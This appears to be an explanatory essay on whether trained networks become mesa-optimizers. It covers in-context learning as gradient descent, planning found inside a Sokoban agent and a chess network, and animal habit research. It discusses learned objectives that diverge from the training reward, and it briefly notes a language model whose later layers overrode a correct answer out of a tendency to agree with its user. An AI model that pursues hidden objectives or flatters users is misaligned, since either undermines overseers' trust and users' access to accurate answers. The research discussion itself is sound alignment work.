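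With several layers, the network can take a smaller step at each one. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) with η = 0.1, the first layer's step corresponds to a slope of 1. The layer subtracts that slope's predictions from the answers, leaving 1 and 3, and the next layer works on these remainders. The combined slope, which no layer stores, goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, halving its distance from the correct slope of 2 each time.

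Such weights could exist without training ever producing them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and a new rule. On 10,000 fresh problems, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step. After correcting for scale, the researchers averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones and got the same loss. The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than any in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and their predictions closely matched those of a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps.

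The match between a trained single layer and one step of gradient descent is less surprising than it looks. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one such step gives the lowest loss a single linear-attention layer can reach on linear regression problems. The layer can only add up products of its inputs, so it has few other options, and successful training was bound to end up there.

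Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers" and suggested that language models learn in context by similar means, though they noted that their findings covered only small transformers and simple regression. Under the search definition, their conclusion is doubtful for one layer, because the layer never computes the loss L or compares two values of the weights W, and a single step from a fixed starting point amounts to evaluating a formula. A deep stack of layers is a better candidate because it repeatedly improves a provisional answer.

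There is also a description of the layer that doesn't mention learning. Each example votes for its own answer, and its vote counts for more if its input resembles the query. This sounds like looking things up in a memory. But Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, review an old result that the same is true of ordinary training. If gradient descent has trained a linear layer on inputs x₁ to x_T, the layer's output for a new input q is

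W₀q + Σ vₜ (xₜ · q)

where W₀ is the starting weights and vₜ is the error signal from step t, scaled by the learning rate. The trained layer behaves exactly like linear attention over everything it saw in training. Anyone who denies that attention learns, on the grounds that it only retrieves, would have to say the same of gradient descent.

### Pretrained language models and built-in solvers

Regression problems are very different from text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the regression networks were trained on the same kind of problem they were later tested on, whereas language models are trained to predict the next word and acquire in-context learning in the process. They also doubt that the hand-built weights resemble real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99%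 of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This second point is weaker, because many different weight matrices can carry out the same calculation. A stronger objection is that the factor η/N has to change whenever the number of examples does.

Shen and colleagues' best evidence is that the order of examples affects a prompted model more than one trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order. But when they gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, its predictions changed, and by more than they did under versions of gradient descent that are sensitive to order. They also fine-tuned the model (trained its weights further) on the same few examples used in the prompt. The ten most likely next words differed more between the prompted and fine-tuned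 models than between two prompts with the examples rearranged.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting a language model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence against a small learner inside the model, since nobody knows which weights such a learner would adjust. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning one matrix in a middle layer or a deep one, but testing every possible part was computationally infeasible. They leave the equivalence as an open hypothesis and suggest that the model may instead recognize a task it has already learned.

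Designers can also put the optimizer in by hand. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, describe a language model in which every layer solves a regression problem on the context so far. The layer keeps two running totals, G = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, with older material counting for less if the layer chooses to forget it. Its output is

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

where Λ is a penalty that discourages large coefficients. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), G is 20 and H is 10, so with a negligible penalty the answer at 3 is (20/10) × 3, or 6. The gradient step with η = 0.4 had given 12. The layer finds its answer with an iterative method called conjugate gradient, which can keep going until the error is small enough, so some passages take more steps than others.

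The researchers trained versions with up to a billion parameters. These predicted text better than transformers and other recurrent models built on the same plan, but were still worse than transformers at recalling details from the context. MesaNet therefore shows that a language model can benefit from running an optimizer in every layer. It is not evidence that training produces optimizers on its own, because people chose the squared error and wrote the solver. Training determined the keys and values, and therefore the inputs and targets that each layer fits. This is close to the designs Hubinger and colleagues considered, in which ordinary code runs the search and the network supplies the objective, though here the designers also fixed the objective's form.

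### When a transformer stops choosing among stored problems

A network that could run a regression might still score better in training by memorizing the problems it had seen. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training problems to see which strategy a transformer would adopt. Each problem was a hidden list of eight numbers, w, and the answer to an input x was w · x plus noise. The researchers drew M lists at random, trained the network only on those, with fresh inputs and noise every time, and then tested it on new lists.

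The best strategy for the training problems is to check how well each stored list fits the examples, giving list j a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (yᵢ − wⱼ · xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and then to average the stored lists using these weights. The best strategy for new problems is ridge regression, which fits a line while shrinking its slope slightly toward zero. With a single input number, it estimates the slope as

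w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²)

Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 5, and the context holds (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors add up to 5 for the first slope and 45 for the second. With σ² = 0.25, as in the experiment, a chooser puts almost all its weight on slope 1 and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 10/5.25 ≈ 1.90 and predicts 5.71. More examples with slope 2 would bring the ridge estimate closer to 2, but would shift the chooser's weight even further toward 1.

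With up to about 64 training problems, the transformer behaved like the chooser and did badly on new problems. As the number grew, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. With 32,768 problems, it did as well as ridge regression even on problems halfway between two training problems, where memorizing the training problems helps least.

When the number of training problems was just below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, more training on the same problems made the network more like the chooser. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though the chooser would have had a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network might be a chooser that stores problems imprecisely. They replaced each of the chooser's stored problems with a cloud of similar ones, using the spread that worked best on new problems, and the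 transformer still did better than this chooser.

A network trained on a few dozen problems resembles an animal with a fixed set of alternative body forms. A female honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on what the colony feeds it, and no diet will turn it into a third form suited to a new job. The network is slightly more flexible because it blends its stored answers when the evidence is ambiguous. If the stored slopes in the example had been 1 and 3, both would have fitted equally badly, and the network would have averaged them to 2, which happens to be the correct slope.

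Above the threshold, the network's behaviour is more like learning. The network can fit a problem it was never rewarded for fitting in training, which was the most promising criterion for telling learning from other plasticity. But ridge regression is still a fixed rule. If every input is 1 and σ² is 1, it reduces to Σ yᵢ/(n + 1), the same rule the shell-growing animal follows. Like that animal, the network depends on a relation that held throughout its past, and it would presumably keep fitting straight lines to examples that followed a curve. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that diverse training can extend in-context learning to tasks that had zero probability of appearing in training.

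### Two Bayesian strategies

Raventós and colleagues called the second strategy non-Bayesian because it isn't the best response to the problems the network trained on. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reply that both strategies are Bayesian but start from different assumptions. The memorizing strategy assumes that only the training tasks are possible, while the generalizing strategy allows for the whole range they came from. In one of their experiments, a transformer predicted the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. A memorizer compares the counts with those of urns from training, while a generalizer adds one to the count of each colour, as the bandit player did with wins and losses. Someone who thinks that networks only condition on evidence can accept both descriptions.

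Wurgaft and colleagues then asked why training favours one strategy over the other. They modelled the network as a weighted mixture of the two, with

log odds of memorizing = γN¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorizer predicts the training data. C is a penalty for the memorizer's extra complexity, since a program that lists thousands of tasks is longer than one with a general rule. The constants α and γ set how quickly evidence builds up. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the first term and the network generalizes. As N grows, the first term can overtake the penalty, and the network begins to memorize. Adding tasks raises the penalty and narrows the memorizer's advantage, so the switch comes much later.

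With only three fitted constants (the third sets how steeply the penalty rises), the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well, and in regression it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks memorized more, as if their penalty for complexity were smaller. However, the formula is based only on the networks' outputs, so it can't show whether a network contains two separate mechanisms whose influence shifts or one mechanism that changes gradually.

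The two groups also disagree about what happens above the diversity threshold. Raventós and colleagues extended training to two million steps and found that networks above it were still getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both strategies and found that such networks were also approaching the memorizer, and faster than they were approaching ridge regression. They suspect that most would eventually memorize with enough training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers the opposite hypothesis, that above some critical diversity a network never memorizes. Finite experiments can't easily settle this, and it matters less as the number of tasks grows, because the two strategies then give nearly the same answers.

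Recent theory blurs the distinction between choosing from a stored repertoire and learning something new. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the generalizing solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one. Before a network memorizes its training tasks, it captures only their broad statistics, and at that stage it handles new tasks well. If this is right, the general rule is a partly formed repertoire, and the network need not develop a separate learning algorithm and then lose it.

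### Plasticity as a model for in-context learning

The training sets in these experiments never changed, but natural conditions do. Plasticity tends to evolve when conditions vary and a reliable cue is available, while fixed traits do better when conditions are stable or cues are poor. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested whether the same factors determine which kind of learning a transformer relies on. They treat in-context learning as the analogue of plasticity and in-weights learning as the analogue of evolution.

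One of their tasks was to continue a wave, A sin(x + φ), from ten points on it. The researchers controlled the reliability of the cue by adding noise to the points, and the stability of the environment by how much the wave changed from one training step to the next:

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ

Here θ stands for the wave's height A and phase φ, and θ̃ is a fresh random draw of both. When α is 0, the wave at each step is unrelated to the last, and when α is 1, the wave never changes.

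The other task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each of 1,623 characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. A prompt showed two labelled characters, one of which matched the query, so the network could either copy that character's label from the prompt or remember its hidden label. Prompt labels were correct with probability ρ, which the researchers varied from 0.5 to 1. After each training step, every character kept its hidden label with probability γ, and the researchers measured stability as α = 2γ − 1.

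To find out which source a network relied on, they gave it prompts that conflicted with its current training environment and computed

S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

E_context is the squared error between the network's prediction and the answer the prompt implies, and E_weights is the squared error between its prediction and the answer the training environment implies. Suppose the prompt implies 0.8, the training environment implies −0.2, and the network predicts 0.6. The errors are 0.04 and 0.64, so S is 0.64/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.94, which means the network is mostly following the prompt. A score near 0 means it is ignoring the prompt. Scores near 0.5 are ambiguous, because a network that blends the two answers can get the same score as one whose prediction is far from both.

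Ku and colleagues tried 273 combinations of settings with three random starts each, for 819 training runs of 50,000 steps. The results mostly followed the biological prediction. When the environment changed quickly and the cues were good, the networks relied on context. As α approached 1, they moved toward their weights, sharply so when the environment stopped changing altogether. (A heading in the paper reads "Stable environments favor ICL", but the results beneath it and the abstract report the opposite.)

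Raising α in the wave task makes the environment less diverse as well as more stable. When α is high, θ averages over many past draws, so its spread shrinks to √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times its value at α = 0. At α = 0.8, the waves vary only a third as much. Low diversity alone might lead a network to rely on its weights, so the task doesn't completely isolate the effect of stability. The Omniglot labels avoid this problem because each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at any level of stability.

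The score also can't distinguish choosing from learning. A network that picked the closest of many stored waves would follow the prompt almost as well as one that fitted a new wave, and a network can copy the label of a matching character without doing either. Ku and colleagues claim only that the two systems are functionally analogous, because both use whichever source of information is more predictive. They explicitly do not claim that the mechanisms are equivalent.

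### Genetic assimilation and the loss of in-context learning

In genetic assimilation, a trait that once needed an environmental trigger comes to develop without it. Conrad Waddington demonstrated this in fruit flies in 1953. Heat shock during the pupal stage caused some flies to develop wings without the usual cross-vein. Waddington bred from those flies over successive generations and eventually obtained a line that lacked the cross-vein without heat shock.

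Something similar can happen to in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on data where both the context and the weights could supply the right answer. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as the networks came to rely on their weights, while the training loss kept falling. Ku and colleagues saw the same shift on Omniglot in stable conditions. The parallel is limited because a prompt carries some information about the right answer, whereas Waddington's heat shock carried none about which wings were better. The flies changed because Waddington chose which ones to breed.

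The change from in-context to in-weights learning may also be incomplete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strategy that took over was a hybrid that used both the context and associations stored in the weights. The hybrid shared some of its circuitry with in-context learning, which in their set-up could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. Biologists have long suggested that plasticity can prepare the way for genetic change, and Ku and colleagues ask whether early in-context learning does the same for in-weights learning. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, at least some of the help went in the opposite direction, from the partly in-weights hybrid to in-context learning.

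On the wave task, the order was reversed, and at α = 0.8 networks first relied on their weights and only later learned to use the prompt. Ku and colleagues explain both patterns by how hard each strategy is to learn. On Omniglot, using the weights means memorizing 1,623 labels, while using the context means matching two pictures and copying a label. On the wave task, a network can quickly store one approximate wave, but needs a more complex mechanism to fit a new wave to ten points. To measure this difficulty, Ku and colleagues trained networks in environments that strongly favoured one strategy and added up the loss over all of training. The total was lower for in-context learning on Omniglot and for in-weights learning on waves, so in both tasks the networks learned the easier strategy first.

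They then made memorizing easier by reducing the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100. If characters appear at random, it takes about 12,900 draws on average to see all 1,623 at least once, but only about 520 to see all 100. With the smaller set, the networks first relied on their weights and later switched to the context, reversing the usual order. This is the best evidence that the order depends on how hard memorizing is, because the researchers changed that difficulty while holding stability and cue reliability constant.

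The results departed from the biological prediction in one case. When the Omniglot cues were perfectly reliable, networks still relied much more on the context than on memorized labels at the end of training, even if the labels never changed. Biologists would expect plasticity to disappear in such conditions because organisms use resources to maintain it. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no extra resources to keep in-context learning, since it computes attention whether or not it uses the result. They also suggest that memorizing the labels may have been too demanding.

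A third possibility is that training ended too soon. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also used Omniglot with permanent labels and a matching example in every prompt. The networks' ability to learn new characters from context rose early, then gradually declined as they memorized the labels. The networks and measurements were different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but a preference that lasts 50,000 steps may not be permanent.

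### Where the target of the inner step comes from

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the attention layer predicted 6 for an input of 3. Changing the answers in the prompt to −2 and −4 makes it predict −6, and the layer still reduces its error, but on different data. Keeping the original prompt and reversing the sign of the layer's output weights also gives −6, but the layer then increases its error on the examples. Somebody who saw only the −6 couldn't tell which change had been made. The prompt supplies the data, while the weights determine whether the layer reduces or increases its error on that data.

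In this limited sense, a frozen network can contribute something of its own to an optimization. Here it contributes a direction for correcting predictions, and whether reducing prediction error counts as having a goal is a separate question. Such a calculation can also use reward. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, prove that, with suitable weights and under simplifying conditions, attention over earlier outputs and their scores can act like a step of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The scores come from the prompt, so if a user swapped the high and low scores, the same weights would push the model toward the outputs previously scored worst.

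We also can't infer a network's target from whether it chooses from a stored repertoire or learns something new. Suppose two agents were trained in mazes where every door was red. One memorized a hundred mazes, and the other can learn the layout of any maze it enters. Either agent could be heading for the door or for something red.

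## Do trained networks search, and do they store an objective?

Testing the agents in more mazes would eventually show whether each was heading for the door or for something red, but not what inside the agent makes it rank one destination above another. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the network for the two things Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, a search and an explicitly represented objective. They have come closest to finding both in a small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

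### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments had four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The reward was −0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off, and +10 for finishing the level. Solving a level in 30 steps therefore gave a total reward of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

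Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained such a network for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. They used a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues, with three layers that run three times before every move. The training was model-free, and the network had no built-in planning routine. After training, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

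The network does better with extra computing time. When the researchers showed it the opening position for six extra steps before letting it move, its success rate rose by 4.7%. On the levels that it solved only with this extra time, it had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Without the forced wait, the network sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles, and networks retrained with an option to wait at a smaller penalty replaced many of the circling steps with waiting. So most of the circling seems to give the network more time to compute. This is evidence that the network isn't a lookup table, but any method that improves an answer step by step would benefit from extra time, whether or not it compares alternatives.

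Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another network of the same design. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

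To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists of examples in which the decoded route changed after leading to a dead end.

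### How the plan forms

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plan to individual parts of the 2024 network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The paper classed 59 of these as path channels, which record where the boxes and the agent will go. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square.

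The researchers then erased the information that selected channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Editing the box- and agent-movement channels redirected the agent's next action in 88.1% of cases.

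A corridor shows how a path forms. Suppose a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 5, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealized version of the calculation, the box activates square 1 of a "box right" channel and the target activates square 4. The network then applies small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. One kernel copies activation forward along the direction of the push and another copies it backward:

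h(x) ← h(x) + w·h(x − 1) + w·h(x + 1)

Here h(x) is the activation at square x and w is the strength of the kernels. After one update, squares 2 and 3 are active and the two paths have met. The update also spreads activation to squares 0 and 5, where there is nothing to push, so the network adds negative values at such places to stop the path. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activation between channels for different directions. These kernels have smaller weights, so paths go straight where possible.

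Walls also produce negative values, and the kernels that extend a path carry these values back along it. On one 20 by 20 level, a path growing back from the target went up a corridor, turned, and ran into a wall. The negative values spread back along the path until a different turn, which had been weaker, replaced the first one. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept a path that went through the wall.

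Channels for different directions also suppress one another on the same square. If a box has two equally good routes, both are active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. Both routes stayed active when the suppressing weights were removed.

Paths fade as they get longer, and on a 40 by 40 board the network could not extend them beyond 10 to 15 squares. The researchers replaced the output layer, which fits only 10 by 10 boards, and multiplied the kernels that update the memory by a constant. The network then solved a 40 by 40 level. The main text of the 2025 paper gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix attributes the success to 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. Either way, the result is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to choose which weights to change. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in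 four other networks trained from different starting values.

### Whether this is search

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network they studied didn't do this. They found no values attached to individual plans, and the thinking time the network needed for a level was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

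In 2025, after finding the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network is an inner optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. In their account, a path's activation resembles a value because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the path with the strongest activation.

One of their tests shows how unusual this value is. They made a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the network's memory so that both routes were two squares short of completion. The network took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, it took the shorter. The network seems to take whichever path connects sooner or more strongly, regardless of length. Normally all paths grow from nothing at about the same speed, so it usually takes the shorter one.

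The Sokoban network searches internally, at least in a modest form, even though it never compares the routes' lengths. It extends several candidate paths, drops those that fail and keeps one, and can do all this before touching a box. Breadth-first search, a textbook search algorithm, finds shortest routes in much the same way. It extends every route one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal, also without comparing lengths.

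The explanation covers how the network finds a path for a box, but not what determines when it leaves one box to work on another, which Taufeeque and colleagues list among the behaviours they can't yet explain. The network could therefore be searching for paths but using learned heuristics to order the pushes, and much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in that order.

### Where the objective might be

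A few channels mark the target squares, and the network builds paths backward from those squares. These marks could be the stored objective, but they only record where the targets are on the current board. If a target moves, the network will push a box to its new position, just as the attention layer fitted different answers when the prompt changed. Representing the targets' positions is also not enough to make the network put boxes on them.

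Another candidate is the network's estimate of future reward, but the network doesn't use this estimate to choose its moves. The estimate comes from a second output, called the critic, which many reinforcement learning networks have and which training uses to adjust the weights. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict the critic's output almost perfectly from the activations, probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. But the moves come from a separate output, so the agent would play exactly as before if someone disconnected the critic after training.

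The path activations do affect the choice, and they differ from the training reward. Taking 13 steps instead of 7 lowers the reward by 0.6, but the activations don't reflect this difference. Taufeeque and colleagues present this as a harmless case of a learned value that differs from the reward. The network could equally be using a shortcut to pursue the original objective. Breadth-first search would also return the longer route if given a head start there, and we would attribute the result to the head start, not to a preference for long routes.

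The remaining possibility is that the objective exists only in the weights that link these parts. Some kernels start paths at targets, others stop paths there, and together they cause boxes to end up on targets, although no single part represents that outcome. This possibility fits the evidence best and resembles the target of Demski's complicated controller. Whether such an objective counts as "explicitly represented" depends on how strictly we read the 2019 definition. On a strict reading it doesn't, so the Sokoban network searches but isn't an inner optimizer.

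### An experiment that would retarget it

If the network stores an objective in an identifiable place, a small change there should retarget the network in Flint's sense. Most published interventions don't test this. Bush and colleagues, for example, changed the route a box took, but the box still ended up on a target.

The closest thing to a retargeting test is in the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. Editing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's behaviour accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% under the most favourable scoring. The same kind of edit with the box-direction probe worked in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% under the most favourable scoring. Perhaps the network doesn't first choose a target and then plan a way to reach it. Or the probe may have been poor, since the later work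 showed that the path probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

A simple experiment would edit the channels that mark targets so that they mark an empty square instead. If the network then pushed a box there, that would suggest the channels guide its planning, but a network that had only learned responses and did no planning might do the same, because the edit changes the network's internal representation of the board.

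A more informative experiment would try to give the network a goal that redrawing the board could not convey, such as always filling the leftmost target first. Researchers would look for a small change to the weights between the target channels and the path channels that produces this goal, then test it on new levels. If the network pursued the new goal nearly as reliably as the old one, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, they would have good reason to think the objective is stored in those weights. Neither group reports an experiment like this.

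Retargeting could also succeed only in part. The kernels that extend paths would work for any destination, but some of the network's habits suit only the original one. For example, it avoids pushing a box against a wall if it would later need to move the box away. If a new goal made walls good places for boxes, this habit would hinder the network until somebody found and changed it too. The more a network depends on such habits, the less we could achieve by changing its goal alone.

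### Look-ahead in a chess network

Similar evidence comes from a much larger network trained for practical use. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine combines this network with a hand-written tree search, but they ran the network alone, once per position. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version couldn't.

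In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations at the square where that third move would land with activations from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The same replacement at the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialized copy of the network.

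Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied look-ahead as far as the seventh move and examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we'd expect if it were comparing the two lines. Cruz concedes that sophisticated pattern matching might produce the same results.

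Even when a network looks ahead, it may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move each layer of the same network would choose. It collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but the later layers had shifted toward safer play. Steering the activations against this preference recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

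The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates for the positions after the two moves and found that the estimate was higher after the correct move in 97.0% of these puzzles. The training objective would also have favoured the correct move. So the network had looked ahead along the winning line and could rate the resulting position as better, yet it still played the other move. In the full engine, the tree search uses these estimates to select moves and, given enough time, recovers the lost solutions. The network need not choose by them when it plays alone, so finding a value inside a network doesn't establish that the network chooses by it.

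### Plans and reward signals in language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a simpler kind of planning in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations represented candidate words for the end of that line. Suppressing one candidate in the activations, or inserting a different word there, changed the ending, and the words leading up to it changed to fit.

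This shows that a word the model hasn't yet written can shape the words before it, but not that the model scores candidate words against an objective of its own. The demand for a rhyme came from the prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations apply only to the prompt the researchers examined. An explanation based on the weights, like theirs for Sokoban, applies to every input.

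Language models can also lose a correct answer before the output, as the chess network did. Sandmann and colleagues cite cases in which middle layers held the right answer and later layers overrode it. In one case, the prompt contained false examples. In another, from 2026, the cause was the model's tendency to agree with its user.

The strongest hint of an inner reinforcement learner in a language model comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, simple reward tasks in its prompt and looked for activity that matched a reward-prediction error:

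δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the learner expected from its previous situation, V(s′) is the value of the new situation, and γ discounts future value. If a learner expects 0.6 and receives 1 with nothing more to come, δ is 0.4. In a bandit task with one pull at a time, δ reduces to r − v, the correction in the two-armed bandit's learning formula.

Demircan and colleagues found activity that closely matched these errors, and intervening on it disrupted the model's value estimates. A network that only counted wins and pulls could reach the same estimates without computing the error, so this result is evidence that a learning algorithm runs in the activations, at least for these tasks. It is weaker evidence about whose objective the algorithm optimizes, because the rewards came from the prompt.

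## Does behaviour follow the value and the effects of actions?

A network can contain plans or reward signals without acting on them, so finding them inside it doesn't show what its behaviour is for. Animal psychologists study the same problem through behaviour. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever might press because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing, much as the scent of fish triggers helmet growth in *Daphnia*. Two such rats could press equally often as long as nothing changes, so psychologists change the value of the food, or the effect of pressing, and see whether the rat presses less.

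### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer produced anything, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

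A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. No food arrived during the pressing test, so the rats couldn't learn by pressing that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), passing the test has these two requirements: the animal must know what the action produces, and must evaluate that outcome by its current needs.

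Rats sometimes work for a food they know is bad. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then received an injection that made them ill. They later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again, although Rescorla found an effect without the second taste. In the paper's own experiments, rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Illness reduced the second action but not the first, while a further taste before the test reduced the first as well. Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, which would not require the rat to know what the action produces. So whether a rat stops responding doesn't prove whether its action was goal-directed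 or a habit.

### Contingency degradation

The other test keeps the food attractive but makes the action pointless. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version in which the experimenters divided each session into seconds. The first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. They then added free pellets, so that every second without a press had the same 1-in-20 chance. The effect of pressing is

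ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

and the free pellets lowered it from 0.05 to 0. A rat that pressed in 20 seconds of every minute would earn one pellet on average and get two free, while a rat that never pressed would get three free. But a press was still followed by food as often as before, so a rat that tracked only this would have no reason to stop.

Free food also makes animals less hungry, so the experimenters compared the lever with another that earned a different kind of pellet. The same free pellets arrived in both cases, but pressing the second lever was still the only way to get that lever's kind. *Controlling one's world* describes the same control with primates and two kinds of juice. Researchers usually call an animal goal-directed if it responds less once the action is pointless, and call the action a habit if the animal keeps responding at the same rate.

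### The effect of long training

After moderate training, rats generally press less for a devalued food. After extensive training they often keep pressing, which psychologists take as the sign of a habit, an action that a cue triggers whatever its outcome is now worth. Long training also slows the response to contingency degradation. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, reproduced this slowing with a pair of recurrent networks. One chose the actions, and the other served as a simpler reference. Training rewarded good choices but penalized the reference network for complexity and the first network for departing from the reference. Over a long period of reward, the reference network came to favour the rewarded action too, so the first network was penalized more for choosing differently. The slowing was weaker when the researchers removed the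 reference network. Since the penalty acts only through training, this models habits stored in the weights, not in the activations.

Long training makes actions habitual less reliably than textbook accounts suggest. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 50 training sessions, and again after at least 100.

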